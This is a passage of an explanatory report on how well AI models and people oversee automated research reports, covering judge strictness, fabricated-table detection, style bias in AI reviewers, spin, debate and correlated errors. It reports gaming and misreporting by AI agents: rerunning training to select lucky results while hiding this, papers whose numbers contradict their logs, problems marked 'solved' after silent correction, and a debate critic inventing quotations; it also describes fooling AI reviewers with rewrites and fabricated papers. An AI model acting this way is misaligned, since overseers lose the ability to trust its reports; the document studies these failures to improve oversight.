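Both judges were consistent with themselves. GPT-6 Astra's four gradings all agreed on 90% of the questions, so random variation does not explain the gap. But a consistent judge can still be too strict or too lenient. Nobody settled the questions on which the two judges disagreed, so it isn't clear which was more accurate.

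Requiring a perfect score turns small differences in judges' strictness into large differences in pass rates. If a judge failed 8% of questions at random, about 22% of papers would pass all 18 questions (0.92¹⁸). If another judge failed 4%, about 48% would pass. The real judges differed by 5.4 percentage points per question on average, though their failures were concentrated in certain agents' papers rather than spread at random.

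The figure of 21 passes out of 135 therefore applies only to these papers, this judge and this rule. It can't be compared with a pass rate from another benchmark, and a company that adopts "passes the integrity check" as a standard would need to name the judge. Comparisons between agents are safer if the same judge graded all of them. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's and the most in those by the open-weight models. Since Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, produced the same ranking as GPT-6 Astra, it is less likely that GPT-6 Astra's ranking came only from bias toward its own company.

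Relative to GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. That could be favouritism, but with only 30 papers the difference between companies was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software and had different access to files, so the model may not be the only reason they disagreed.

The number-tracing program and the official judge gave different results for Opus 5.5. The program certified only 14% of the numbers in that agent's papers, compared with 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the judge rated the integrity of Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly. Only two or three of the judge's questions per paper were about tracing numbers, so an agent that gets its headline figures right can score well even if many of its other numbers are hard to trace.

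Part of the gap probably comes from how agents label their files. The program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers. If about 92% of those certificates were right, it must have certified at least 70% of the correct numbers there, about twice its average rate. GPT-6 Astra's files may have had clearer labels. The low figure for Opus 5.5 is a reason to look more closely at its papers, but not evidence that most of their numbers were wrong.

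### Correct numbers from the luckiest run

A report can mislead even when every number in it comes from the right file. In an evaluation called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could discover a new method for training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. They had to match the improvement from a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

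When the agents struggled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, which let them benefit from random variation. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

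Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. Suppose a method's accuracy equals the baseline's on average and varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten runs will then beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. A number-tracing program would pass this result, because the code runs and did produce it. To catch the problem, the overseer has to count the runs in the log, or repeat the chosen method with new random seeds and check whether the gain persists.

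After the researchers removed the gains from reruns and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none. These cases show that an agent can knowingly select its results and still write a report in which no single figure is false. With only two agents on one task, they don't show how often agents do this.

A model can look for this kind of selection if it has the records. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives a model auditor the paper along with the code and logs of every configuration the agent tried. The auditor checks whether the reported test score is much higher than the scores on the training data and the validation data (set aside for choosing between versions), whether the paper explains the gap, and whether the agent reported only the run with the best test score. The first two checks could in principle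 work from a paper that printed all three scores, but the third always needs the logs.

### Looking for invented tables without the records

Overseers often have no logs, so it would be useful if they could spot invented results from the report alone. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, tested this with papers on language technology. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 976 papers with made-up results and compared these papers' tables with those in 1,012 recent human-written papers.

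The method measures how predictable a table's headings and row labels are to a language model, does the same for its digits, and compares the two scores. A model can easily imitate the usual headings, but the numbers it invents tend to differ from measured ones. The invented tables had more repeated values, smoother trends and fewer decimal places. The human-made tables more often contained numbers related by simple arithmetic, such as a result and its improvement over a baseline. A conventional classifier then combined these signs into a score for each paper.

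With its threshold set to wrongly flag about 5% of human papers, the classifier caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers but only 22% of papers by the newer GPT-5.2, which were not in its training data. The task was also hard for people. Three doctoral students rated 50 tables, and their ratings ranked an invented table as more suspicious than a real one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

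If 2% of ordinary papers contained invented tables like GPT-5.2's, only about 8% of the papers the classifier flagged would contain them. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using it to choose papers to check by hand, not as evidence of misconduct.

The comparison set contained no AI-written papers with genuine results, so the classifier may have partly learned how AI systems lay out tables. Its false-alarm rate on automated reports with genuine results is unknown. It is also poorly suited to catching the mix-ups that were most common in *Into the Unknown*, because a misattributed number usually comes from a real experiment and is as irregular as any other measured value.

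### What a text-only check must miss

A text-only check can't reveal that an agent kept the best of ten runs if the report presents it as the only one. Nor can it reveal a number copied from the wrong experiment and repeated consistently, results for a baseline the agent never ran, nine random seeds reported as ten, a second round of shrinkage described only as "adjusted", or a confidence score the agent never calculated. A careless agent may expose the flaw by contradicting itself, but a better writer will do so less often.

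*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test of the auditing approach from *The More You Automate* on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right half of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5% of the time with the records of the agent's work.

A reviewer that sees only the text can also give higher scores to a less reliable author. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer science papers each, then compared the papers with the code and logs by hand. They found numbers or methods that did not match the records in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% of those by Moonshot's Kimi Code. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which saw only the manuscripts, gave Claude Code the highest average score, 5.45 out of 10,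 compared with 4.93 for Codex. Claude Code's average was slightly above that of human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

When reviewing agents could see the code and logs, Claude Code's score fell by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42, which nearly closed the gap between them. The reviewers were also different models, so access to the code and logs may not explain the whole change. Claude Code's papers may also have had better ideas, which would justify a higher score. But a high text-only score didn't mean the numbers matched the experiments.

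Access to records helps only if the agent kept them. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of files or records the task required, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a training log for each random seed. If an agent never logged its discarded runs, the overseer can't count them and has to repeat the experiment.

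## Does polished wording hide flaws from a model?

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer may have given Claude Code's papers high scores because they were well written or because their ideas were better. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers rewrite a paper without changing its results and have a model review both versions.

### Same results, different wording

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, did this with 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each paper. One imitated the vocabulary and sentence patterns of native English writers, and another those of non-native writers, both without grammatical mistakes. The other two differed in confidence, so that "coaching raises employment" in one might be "coaching appears to raise employment" in the other. Six models then reviewed each version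 separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

Native-sounding English made almost no difference to the scores, but all six models scored the confident versions higher than the hedged ones, by 0.1 to 0.8 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%, with the rest tied. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 20% and 8%.

A small difference in score can change whether a paper near the pass mark is accepted. With a pass mark of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. Some of these splits would happen by chance, because a model's scores vary from run to run, but those should favor each version about equally often. The difference of 18 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the effect of wording than either percentage alone. The difference was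 about 5 points for both GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Most of this effect comes from models giving hedged writing lower scores. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The originals had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the hedged versions had 13.6, and the confident versions had 0.8.

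A reviewer could defend part of the penalty, since "appears to raise" is a weaker claim than "raises". An automatic check of factual consistency also scored the hedged versions lowest of the four, though still at 0.895 out of 1. But the tables and experiments were the same in every version. If the data on the training centres justify only "may raise", these reviewers would tend to score the cautious report lower even though it is the better one.

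Sonnet 4.6's scores matched those of human reviewers most closely, but it also had the strongest preference for confident wording. The experiment measured only scores, and nobody had planted errors in the papers, so it doesn't show whether a confident tone makes a model less likely to find a wrong baseline.

### Rewriting a paper to please the reviewer

Ananya (2026) described the weaknesses of AI reviewers in a July *Science News* article, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Two conference papers from the same year provide experimental evidence, one using real papers and the other invented ones.

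In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite each of 60 real ICLR submissions, given the paper and an AI review of it. Each rewrite cost about $0.25, and nobody ran new experiments or checked the new text. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, the rewrites scored an average of 0.45 points higher than the originals on a 10-point scale.

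This is a weaker test of wording than the one by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, because the rewriting model was given the review and could address its criticisms. Some edits also changed the substance by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support. Scores rose on average even though at least some rewrites made a paper less accurate.

The rewrites also contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust". The added hedging seems to conflict with the penalty for hedging, but so much else changed that other edits may have outweighed the penalty.

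The models' scores were unreliable to begin with. They correlated only weakly with human scores (0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They were also higher, averaging 7.3 for the GPT reviewer and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about AI research that nobody had done. Each paper used one of five broad kinds of manipulation, or all five together. Three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged the models' scores.

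The researchers set two pass marks using 200 real ICLR submissions. The strict mark was meant to pass about 32% of real papers, the share the conference had accepted. The lenient mark was the lowest score at which people were at least as likely to accept a real paper as to reject it.

| Manipulation | Passed, strict mark | Passed, lenient mark | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
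|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Decorative statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Surface polish | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Papers using even the least successful manipulation passed the strict threshold about as often as real submissions. Surface polish worked less well than exaggerated improvements, so the size of the claimed result probably mattered more than the polish. The experiment can't show how much polish helped, because it didn't include plainly written versions of the same invented papers.

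A passing score doesn't always mean that the reviewer overlooked something visible, because these were text-only checks.

More worryingly, the reviewers sometimes passed papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. Depending on the manipulation, o3 flagged 26% to 51% of the papers. It still passed 26% to 52% of those it flagged, most often when they contained decorative statistics. In three of the six conditions, o4-mini passed every paper it flagged, but these were only a handful of papers.

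Jiang and colleagues then tried to make the reviewers more suspicious by requiring each review to state whether the paper appeared fabricated and to quote evidence. Across 50 real papers and 50 invented ones, the share that drew at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed the strict mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra passes may have been deserved, since these figures combine real and invented papers, but the additional warnings didn't lower the scores overall.

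One suggested remedy is to bar any flagged paper from acceptance unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. The flag would then affect the decision, but the remedy requires a model that raises few false alarms. Under the new instructions, o3 flagged 82% of the invented papers and 45% of the real ones, so nearly half of the real papers would have needed an override. When detection was its only task, o3 flagged 98% of the invented papers and 84% of the real ones.

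### Conclusions that flatter the results

A report can also mislead with accurate numbers by stressing the favourable ones, which medical researchers call spin. For example, a trial may fail on its primary outcome, the one it was designed to test, while its conclusion emphasises a subgroup that improved. The sentence about women over 50 in the training report would be spin if coaching had made no difference to trainees as a whole.

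*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) compared how models interpreted the same cancer trials from abstracts with and without spin. The models were more susceptible to spin than clinicians and medical researchers, even though they could detect it accurately when asked. They also repeated the spin in plain-language summaries. An overseer who asks a model to summarise a report may therefore get a summary that repeats the report's spin, even if the model would have identified it when asked directly.

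Asking a model directly about spin can work very well. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model scored each of 60 abstracts with known answers four times. Its recall was 100%, and it correctly cleared 91% of the abstracts without spin. It then found possible or probable spin in 296 of 663 abstracts, or 44.6%. If its recall and false-alarm rate were the same on those abstracts, the true share would be (0.446 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 39%.

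*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) describes a way to test for spin without asking a model about it. Three older OpenAI models judged whether each of 250 cancer trials had achieved its primary outcome, first from the abstract's conclusions alone and later from the whole abstract. If a model calls a trial successful after reading the conclusions but unsuccessful after reading the whole abstract, the conclusions may be misleading.

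The best of the three, o1, classified 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusions alone and 97% from the full abstract. It misclassified ten failed trials as successful only when it was given just the conclusions. Six of those conclusions left out the primary outcome, one stressed a subgroup, and one mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which was which. The other two stated plainly which treatment had done better, but o1 didn't identify it as the comparison treatment rather than the new one.

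So eight of the ten flags pointed to questionable writing, a precision of 80%. Recall is much less certain. The study also examined ten of the failed trials that o1 had classified correctly from the conclusions, and one of them stressed a favourable subgroup. If a tenth of the roughly 90 trials in that group did the same, the method would have missed about nine cases and caught eight. A sample of ten is far too small to establish the recall, but the method could easily miss half of the spin.

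An overseer could adapt this test to automated reports by asking one copy of a model what the summary implies and another what the tables support. Any disagreement between the two answers would show the overseer which claims to check. The test would miss unfavourable results left out of both the summary and the tables.

### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

Current models also criticize errors without lowering their scores much. In *PaperAnchor*, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reviewed 60 recent papers in several versions. In one version, five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than 90% of the reviews of this version quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while about 10% of the reviews of the clean papers mentioned the same values by coincidence. Yet the errors lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, two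 reviews of the same unchanged paper typically differed by more than that.

In another version, the researchers removed the experiments section and every table. Opus took off about 6 points, Sonnet about 2.5 and Haiku none. A small deduction may be fair if the tables are correct and the wrong numbers look like typing mistakes, but that doesn't justify the small deductions here. In a pilot, a judge that saw the clean and altered papers side by side usually preferred the clean one. A reviewer with only one version can't make that comparison, and its score barely reflected the problems it described in its review.

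Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, measured the same gap with problems that have a definite answer. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each pairing a valid problem with a version made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. They asked 14 models to solve the problems and mark each one "solved" or "cannot solve", without warning them that some might be flawed.

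In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The loads make the left end rise by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that shows that end moving down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then calculated the answer without the gauge reading and marked the problem "solved". The older Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

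Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received. In 11 of those cases, the model described the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. An engineer reading the whole answer would see the warning, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five cases, the correction appeared in the prose but not in the part of the answer meant for software.

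These 11 cases are a narrow sample because eight came from the beam-and-gauge problems, where ignoring a bad reading is a natural fix. Another limitation is that AI raters decided whether an answer had stated the flaw, although numerical checks supported their judgement that the models had solved corrected problems.

A model's skill at solving valid problems did not reliably predict whether it would reject impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, but Opus 4.8 rejected only seven.

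Results could also change sharply between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, then only 12 in a new run started about a day after the first set of tests, with the same prompts and reported model version. An overseer who relied on a single test could have been badly misled.

### Why a warning may not change the verdict

One possible cause is agreeableness, meaning that models tend to do what they are asked even when they detect a problem. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested this with requests for help with research misconduct. Eight models recognised 91% of the most disguised requests as misconduct when asked to judge them, but refused only about a third of these requests. Asking whether the action was acceptable, instead of instructing the model to do it, raised refusals from 52% to 88%.

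The 91% is less impressive than it looks because the models also labeled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct. Still, the effect of the rewording supports the idea that an instruction to complete a task can override a model's objections. A reviewer told to "write a review" may behave differently from one asked "does the main conclusion follow from the evidence?", but the experiment tested assistance with misconduct, not reviewing.

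*PaperAnchor* includes a test in which pressure from an author had no such effect, and the model's corrections depended instead on whether it saw the correct numbers. Sonnet 5.5 was revising papers with errors that favoured the authors' own method, and the lead author had told it in a note not to weaken the headline results. It still corrected every one of those errors when an automatic check showed it the recalculated values. When it had to call the check itself, it left about half of them in place, with or without the note.

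The bias may also arise because most review forms ask about clarity and so reward presentation, but *Style over Substance?* gives evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Reviewers praised the presentation of the confident papers more, but the change in praise barely correlated with the change in score (0.04). They also praised the methods and contribution more, so the wording seems to have affected their judgement of the substance. None of these studies removed the questions about clarity to see whether the bias disappeared.

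There is better evidence that the verdicts offered to a model matter. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models, replacing the verdict "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, before → after | Valid problems solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
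| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

The new form helped Opus 5 without reducing the number of valid problems it solved, but the other three models solved fewer. Sonnet 5.5 made three more rejections but produced four fewer correct solutions, so the change wasn't worthwhile for that model. The form added a new label and also asked for an explanation, and either could have prompted the models to look harder for defects.

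The third possible explanation is that models prefer text written by models, especially related ones. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. That fits such a preference, but Claude may just be harder to sway. Having Claude rewrite the papers too could distinguish between these explanations. The preference for confident wording needs a different explanation, because Opus 5 wrote both the confident and the hedged versions. In King and Worthington's comparison, rewriting human reviews in Claude's style also did not make them win.

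### Do newer models resist?

Some current models are not swayed by polished wording, at least on particular tasks. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible engineering problems without being warned about them. GPT-5.5 gave the confident and hedged versions of a paper the same score 72% of the time. The pass rates in *BadScientist* therefore probably overstate how often current models would pass the same papers, although these models have not reviewed them.

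But Opus 5.5 also deducted only about 6 points when a paper had lost all its experiments and tables. The tasks differ in many ways, but the kind of verdict may partly explain the difference in results. For a problem with contradictory data, the right answer is clearly "cannot solve", whereas a scale from 0 to 100 has no rule for how many points to deduct for a missing experiment. An overseer would do better to read the model's objections, check the serious ones and decide in advance which kinds of error rule out relying on a report.

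None of these experiments tested any of the four statistical flaws in both plain and polished versions of a report. *BadScientist* comes closest with its selective comparisons and decorative statistics, but all of its papers were invented and none had a plain version. A model might recognise regression to the mean among the 20 weakest training centres just as often in elegant prose as in clumsy prose. To find out, researchers would need plain and polished versions of both a flawed report and a sound one. They would need the sound report because polish could also reduce false alarms.

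## Does a model's criticism improve the overseer's decision?

Even if a model found every flaw in the report on job-training centres, the official could still fund the wrong programme by dismissing a valid objection or accepting a mistaken one. Researchers test whether criticism helps by comparing the decisions people make with and without it. They also need to compare both sets of decisions with the model's own verdict, because a person adds nothing if copying the model would have led to a better decision.

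Some experiments replace the human overseer with a weaker model that judges a stronger one, to imitate people overseeing systems more capable than themselves. In others, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a model decides which answer is right.

### People who judge with a model's help

In one of two early OpenAI experiments, people given model-written criticism of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided (Saunders and colleagues, 2022, as described by Recchia and colleagues in *FindTheFlaws*). In the other, in 2024, a model called CriticGPT did better than individual people, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

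The experiment closest to checking statistics had less encouraging results. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) had teams reproduce published social science and look for errors. According to the journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 human-only, AI-assisted or AI-led teams. The human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups, and the AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than the AI-led teams. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) adds that the AI-led teams did especially badly on code that ran but was based on a wrong idea of how to handle the data.

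The teams in the 2025 working paper used much weaker AI tools than the models that now find most of the planted errors in the *BMJ* papers, so their ranking may well have changed. But the experiment shows that adding AI to a team of competent people can make them find fewer errors.

People can also do worse than the model that helps them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Talking to it raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so copying them would have worked better.

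Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In another study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. So an overseer who looks things up after reading a model's verdict may mostly find reasons to agree with it.

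### Too much trust and too little

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of a model's output people should see. Their model searched the web to check sentences written by Google's Gemini. They asked people to rate the 611 sentences the model was least confident about, and varied what the raters saw. The accuracy figures below cover only the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence.

Without help, raters were right 71% of the time when the model was right and 62% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the model was right but significantly lowered it when the model was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 79% and 64% of the time, respectively. This was the only form of help that improved ratings when the model was right without harming them when it was wrong. Seeing two opposing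 cases hardly changed raters' accuracy, possibly because they ignored both.

The benefit was gone by a later round, when practice had raised raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75% to 83%. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output, with the model's verdict and confidence, reduced it.

If a statistical report's summary disagrees with a table, a model could show only the evidence by putting the two conflicting numbers side by side, without calling the report flawed. Showing only evidence is harder when the problem is a bad control group, because that objection is mostly reasoning.

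Shared criticism may also make reviewers' judgments too similar. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, but an editor who sees such close agreement could wrongly assume that the reviewers reached their opinions independently.

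### Debates and weaker judges

In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to decide a question too hard to answer alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

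Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges choosing between two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, chosen without regard to its truth, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is modest. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, so the judges may have ended up no better than guessing. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

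Model judges benefited less consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar models, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in more varied panels.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge claims, in this case about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, whereas advice from a single model lowered it by 1.3 points. But here model judges did better than people after a debate (78.5% against 70.1%). The models may have known more about COVID-19 than about the obscure topics that Carro and colleagues chose.

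*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for the mixed results. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this judge with one that saw only the solver's defence of its work, and scored both on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

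The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

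Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test both conditions in advance on reports with known flaws. The second condition is the harder one to meet in statistics. A judge can check some criticisms directly, by running a program on the input that supposedly breaks it or by recalculating a margin of error. But if the critic says that the 20 weakest centres needed a different control group, the judge has nothing to run and may have to trust the critic. Neither side of a debate can reveal 19 unreported tests unless it has the logs.

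A critic may also cheat. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a critic that routinely invented quotations and claimed that its opponent had misread the question, and a judge that was easily swayed. A text search of the report would catch invented quotations, but not false claims about what a passage means.

### Whether the critic is better than the judge

*FindTheFlaws* helps show who makes the better critic. Its five datasets contain correct and flawed solutions. Four cover medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and Lojban. Experts marked or wrote the errors. Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, and a Claude model judged whether each answer identified the same error as the experts. The table gives the share of errors identified by the best model on each task.

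| Material | Best model | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% | One clinician |
| Graduate-level science | 69% | 79% | OpenAI's o3, given the correct solution |
| Mathematics | 87% | 91% | OpenAI's o3, given the correct solution |
| Arguments about program code | 77% | 60% | Human programmers |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26% | Human programmers |
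| Law | 82% | 59% | Human experts |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% | One expert |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% | Majority of three clinicians |

Experts' clearest advantage was in Lojban, where the human expert did significantly better than every model except o3. The surgeons' lead is too small to be conclusive, since the 95% interval for their score runs from 74% to 95%. In science and mathematics, the higher figures come from o3 rather than from people. When o3 was given the right solution, it could locate errors that models missed without one, but an overseer of a new report has no such solution.

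The 40% matters most for automated reports. Suppose coaching does help trainees, but the report's only evidence is that the weakest centres improved the next year. The conclusion is true, but the argument for it is bad. Both models and people found this kind of flaw much harder to identify, and an overseer who already believes the conclusion has little reason to look for it.

### Accepting an answer until a critic breaks it

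In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that when nobody can check a whole answer, the overseer should let it stand unless a critic points out a specific error that someone can verify. They call this critique-resilient benchmarking.

One model writes a question and its own answer. Any other model may attack them, and one successful attack removes the question. Another model then answers the surviving question, and the question's author must either accept the answer or name an error in it. The author must support the objection with evidence that a judge can check from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. Other models vote on the objection, and if the vote is not unanimous, people decide.

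Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 352 mathematics questions, which took about 90 hours of human work. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' results in mathematics competitions (correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). Judging one alleged error was much easier than answering the question, and even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model, usually judged objections the same way people did.

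An answer that survives criticism can still be wrong. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so the critics must have missed at least one error in each of those pairs. Nearly all of these cases involved weaker models. This count does not include pairs of wrong answers that agree.

The method would work for statistical claims that a short calculation can refute. A critic can prove that 25 trainees don't give a margin of ±3 points, or that always predicting "stays" beats the classifier, but it can't prove in a few lines that small centres differ from large ones for reasons other than chance. A report with a badly chosen group mean would therefore stand, although no expert had approved the choice. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their method suits contested fields such as policy analysis.

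One of their rules may transfer better. It lets a critic also win by showing that an answer leaves out a step needed to check it. Under that rule, a report that feeds "adjusted" scores into another model without explaining the adjustment would fail until its author explained it. An overseer would have to limit the rule to important omissions, since every report leaves something out.

### Errors that neither overseer can see

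A second overseer seems likely to reduce the number of missed errors. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 errors and each of two overseers misses 200 of them (20%). If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 40 errors.

Now suppose that half of each overseer's misses are the same 100 errors, which neither can detect. Each also misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. If these misses are independent, both overseers miss about 11 of those 900 errors (900 × (1/9)² ≈ 11). Together they miss 111 errors, or about 11%, nearly three times as many as before. A third overseer who also can't detect those 100 would reduce the total only to about 101, and adding more like them could not reduce it below 100.

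Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the overseers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If two overseers each miss 20% of flaws, the share they both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The blind spot in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, which is close to what researchers have measured between real models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true or false. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 models to check product descriptions for online shops. The last column below applies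 their correlations to two overseers who each miss 20%.

| Source of the correlation | *ρ* | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0 | 4.0% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, written answers | 0.25 | 8.0% |
| *SynthAVE*, models from different families | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Kohli, average of all pairs | 0.39 | 10.3% |
| The example above | 0.44 | 11.1% |
| *SynthAVE*, models from the same family | 0.53 | 12.5% |

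None of these tasks involved finding statistical flaws, so the table shows a plausible range, not a measurement. The best evidence from research papers is Litvak's test, in which eleven systems together still missed seven of 100 planted errors. Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors, although four runs of o3 had nearly doubled its recall on SPOT.

Choosing models from different companies helps only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of probe, 9.8% of false statements were accepted by both models in a same-family pair, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

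A more accurate second overseer can make a bigger difference. If it misses 10% instead of 20% and the correlation stays at 0.25, the share missed by both falls from 8% to 5%. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. If the correlation rose to 0.5, the share would return to 8%.

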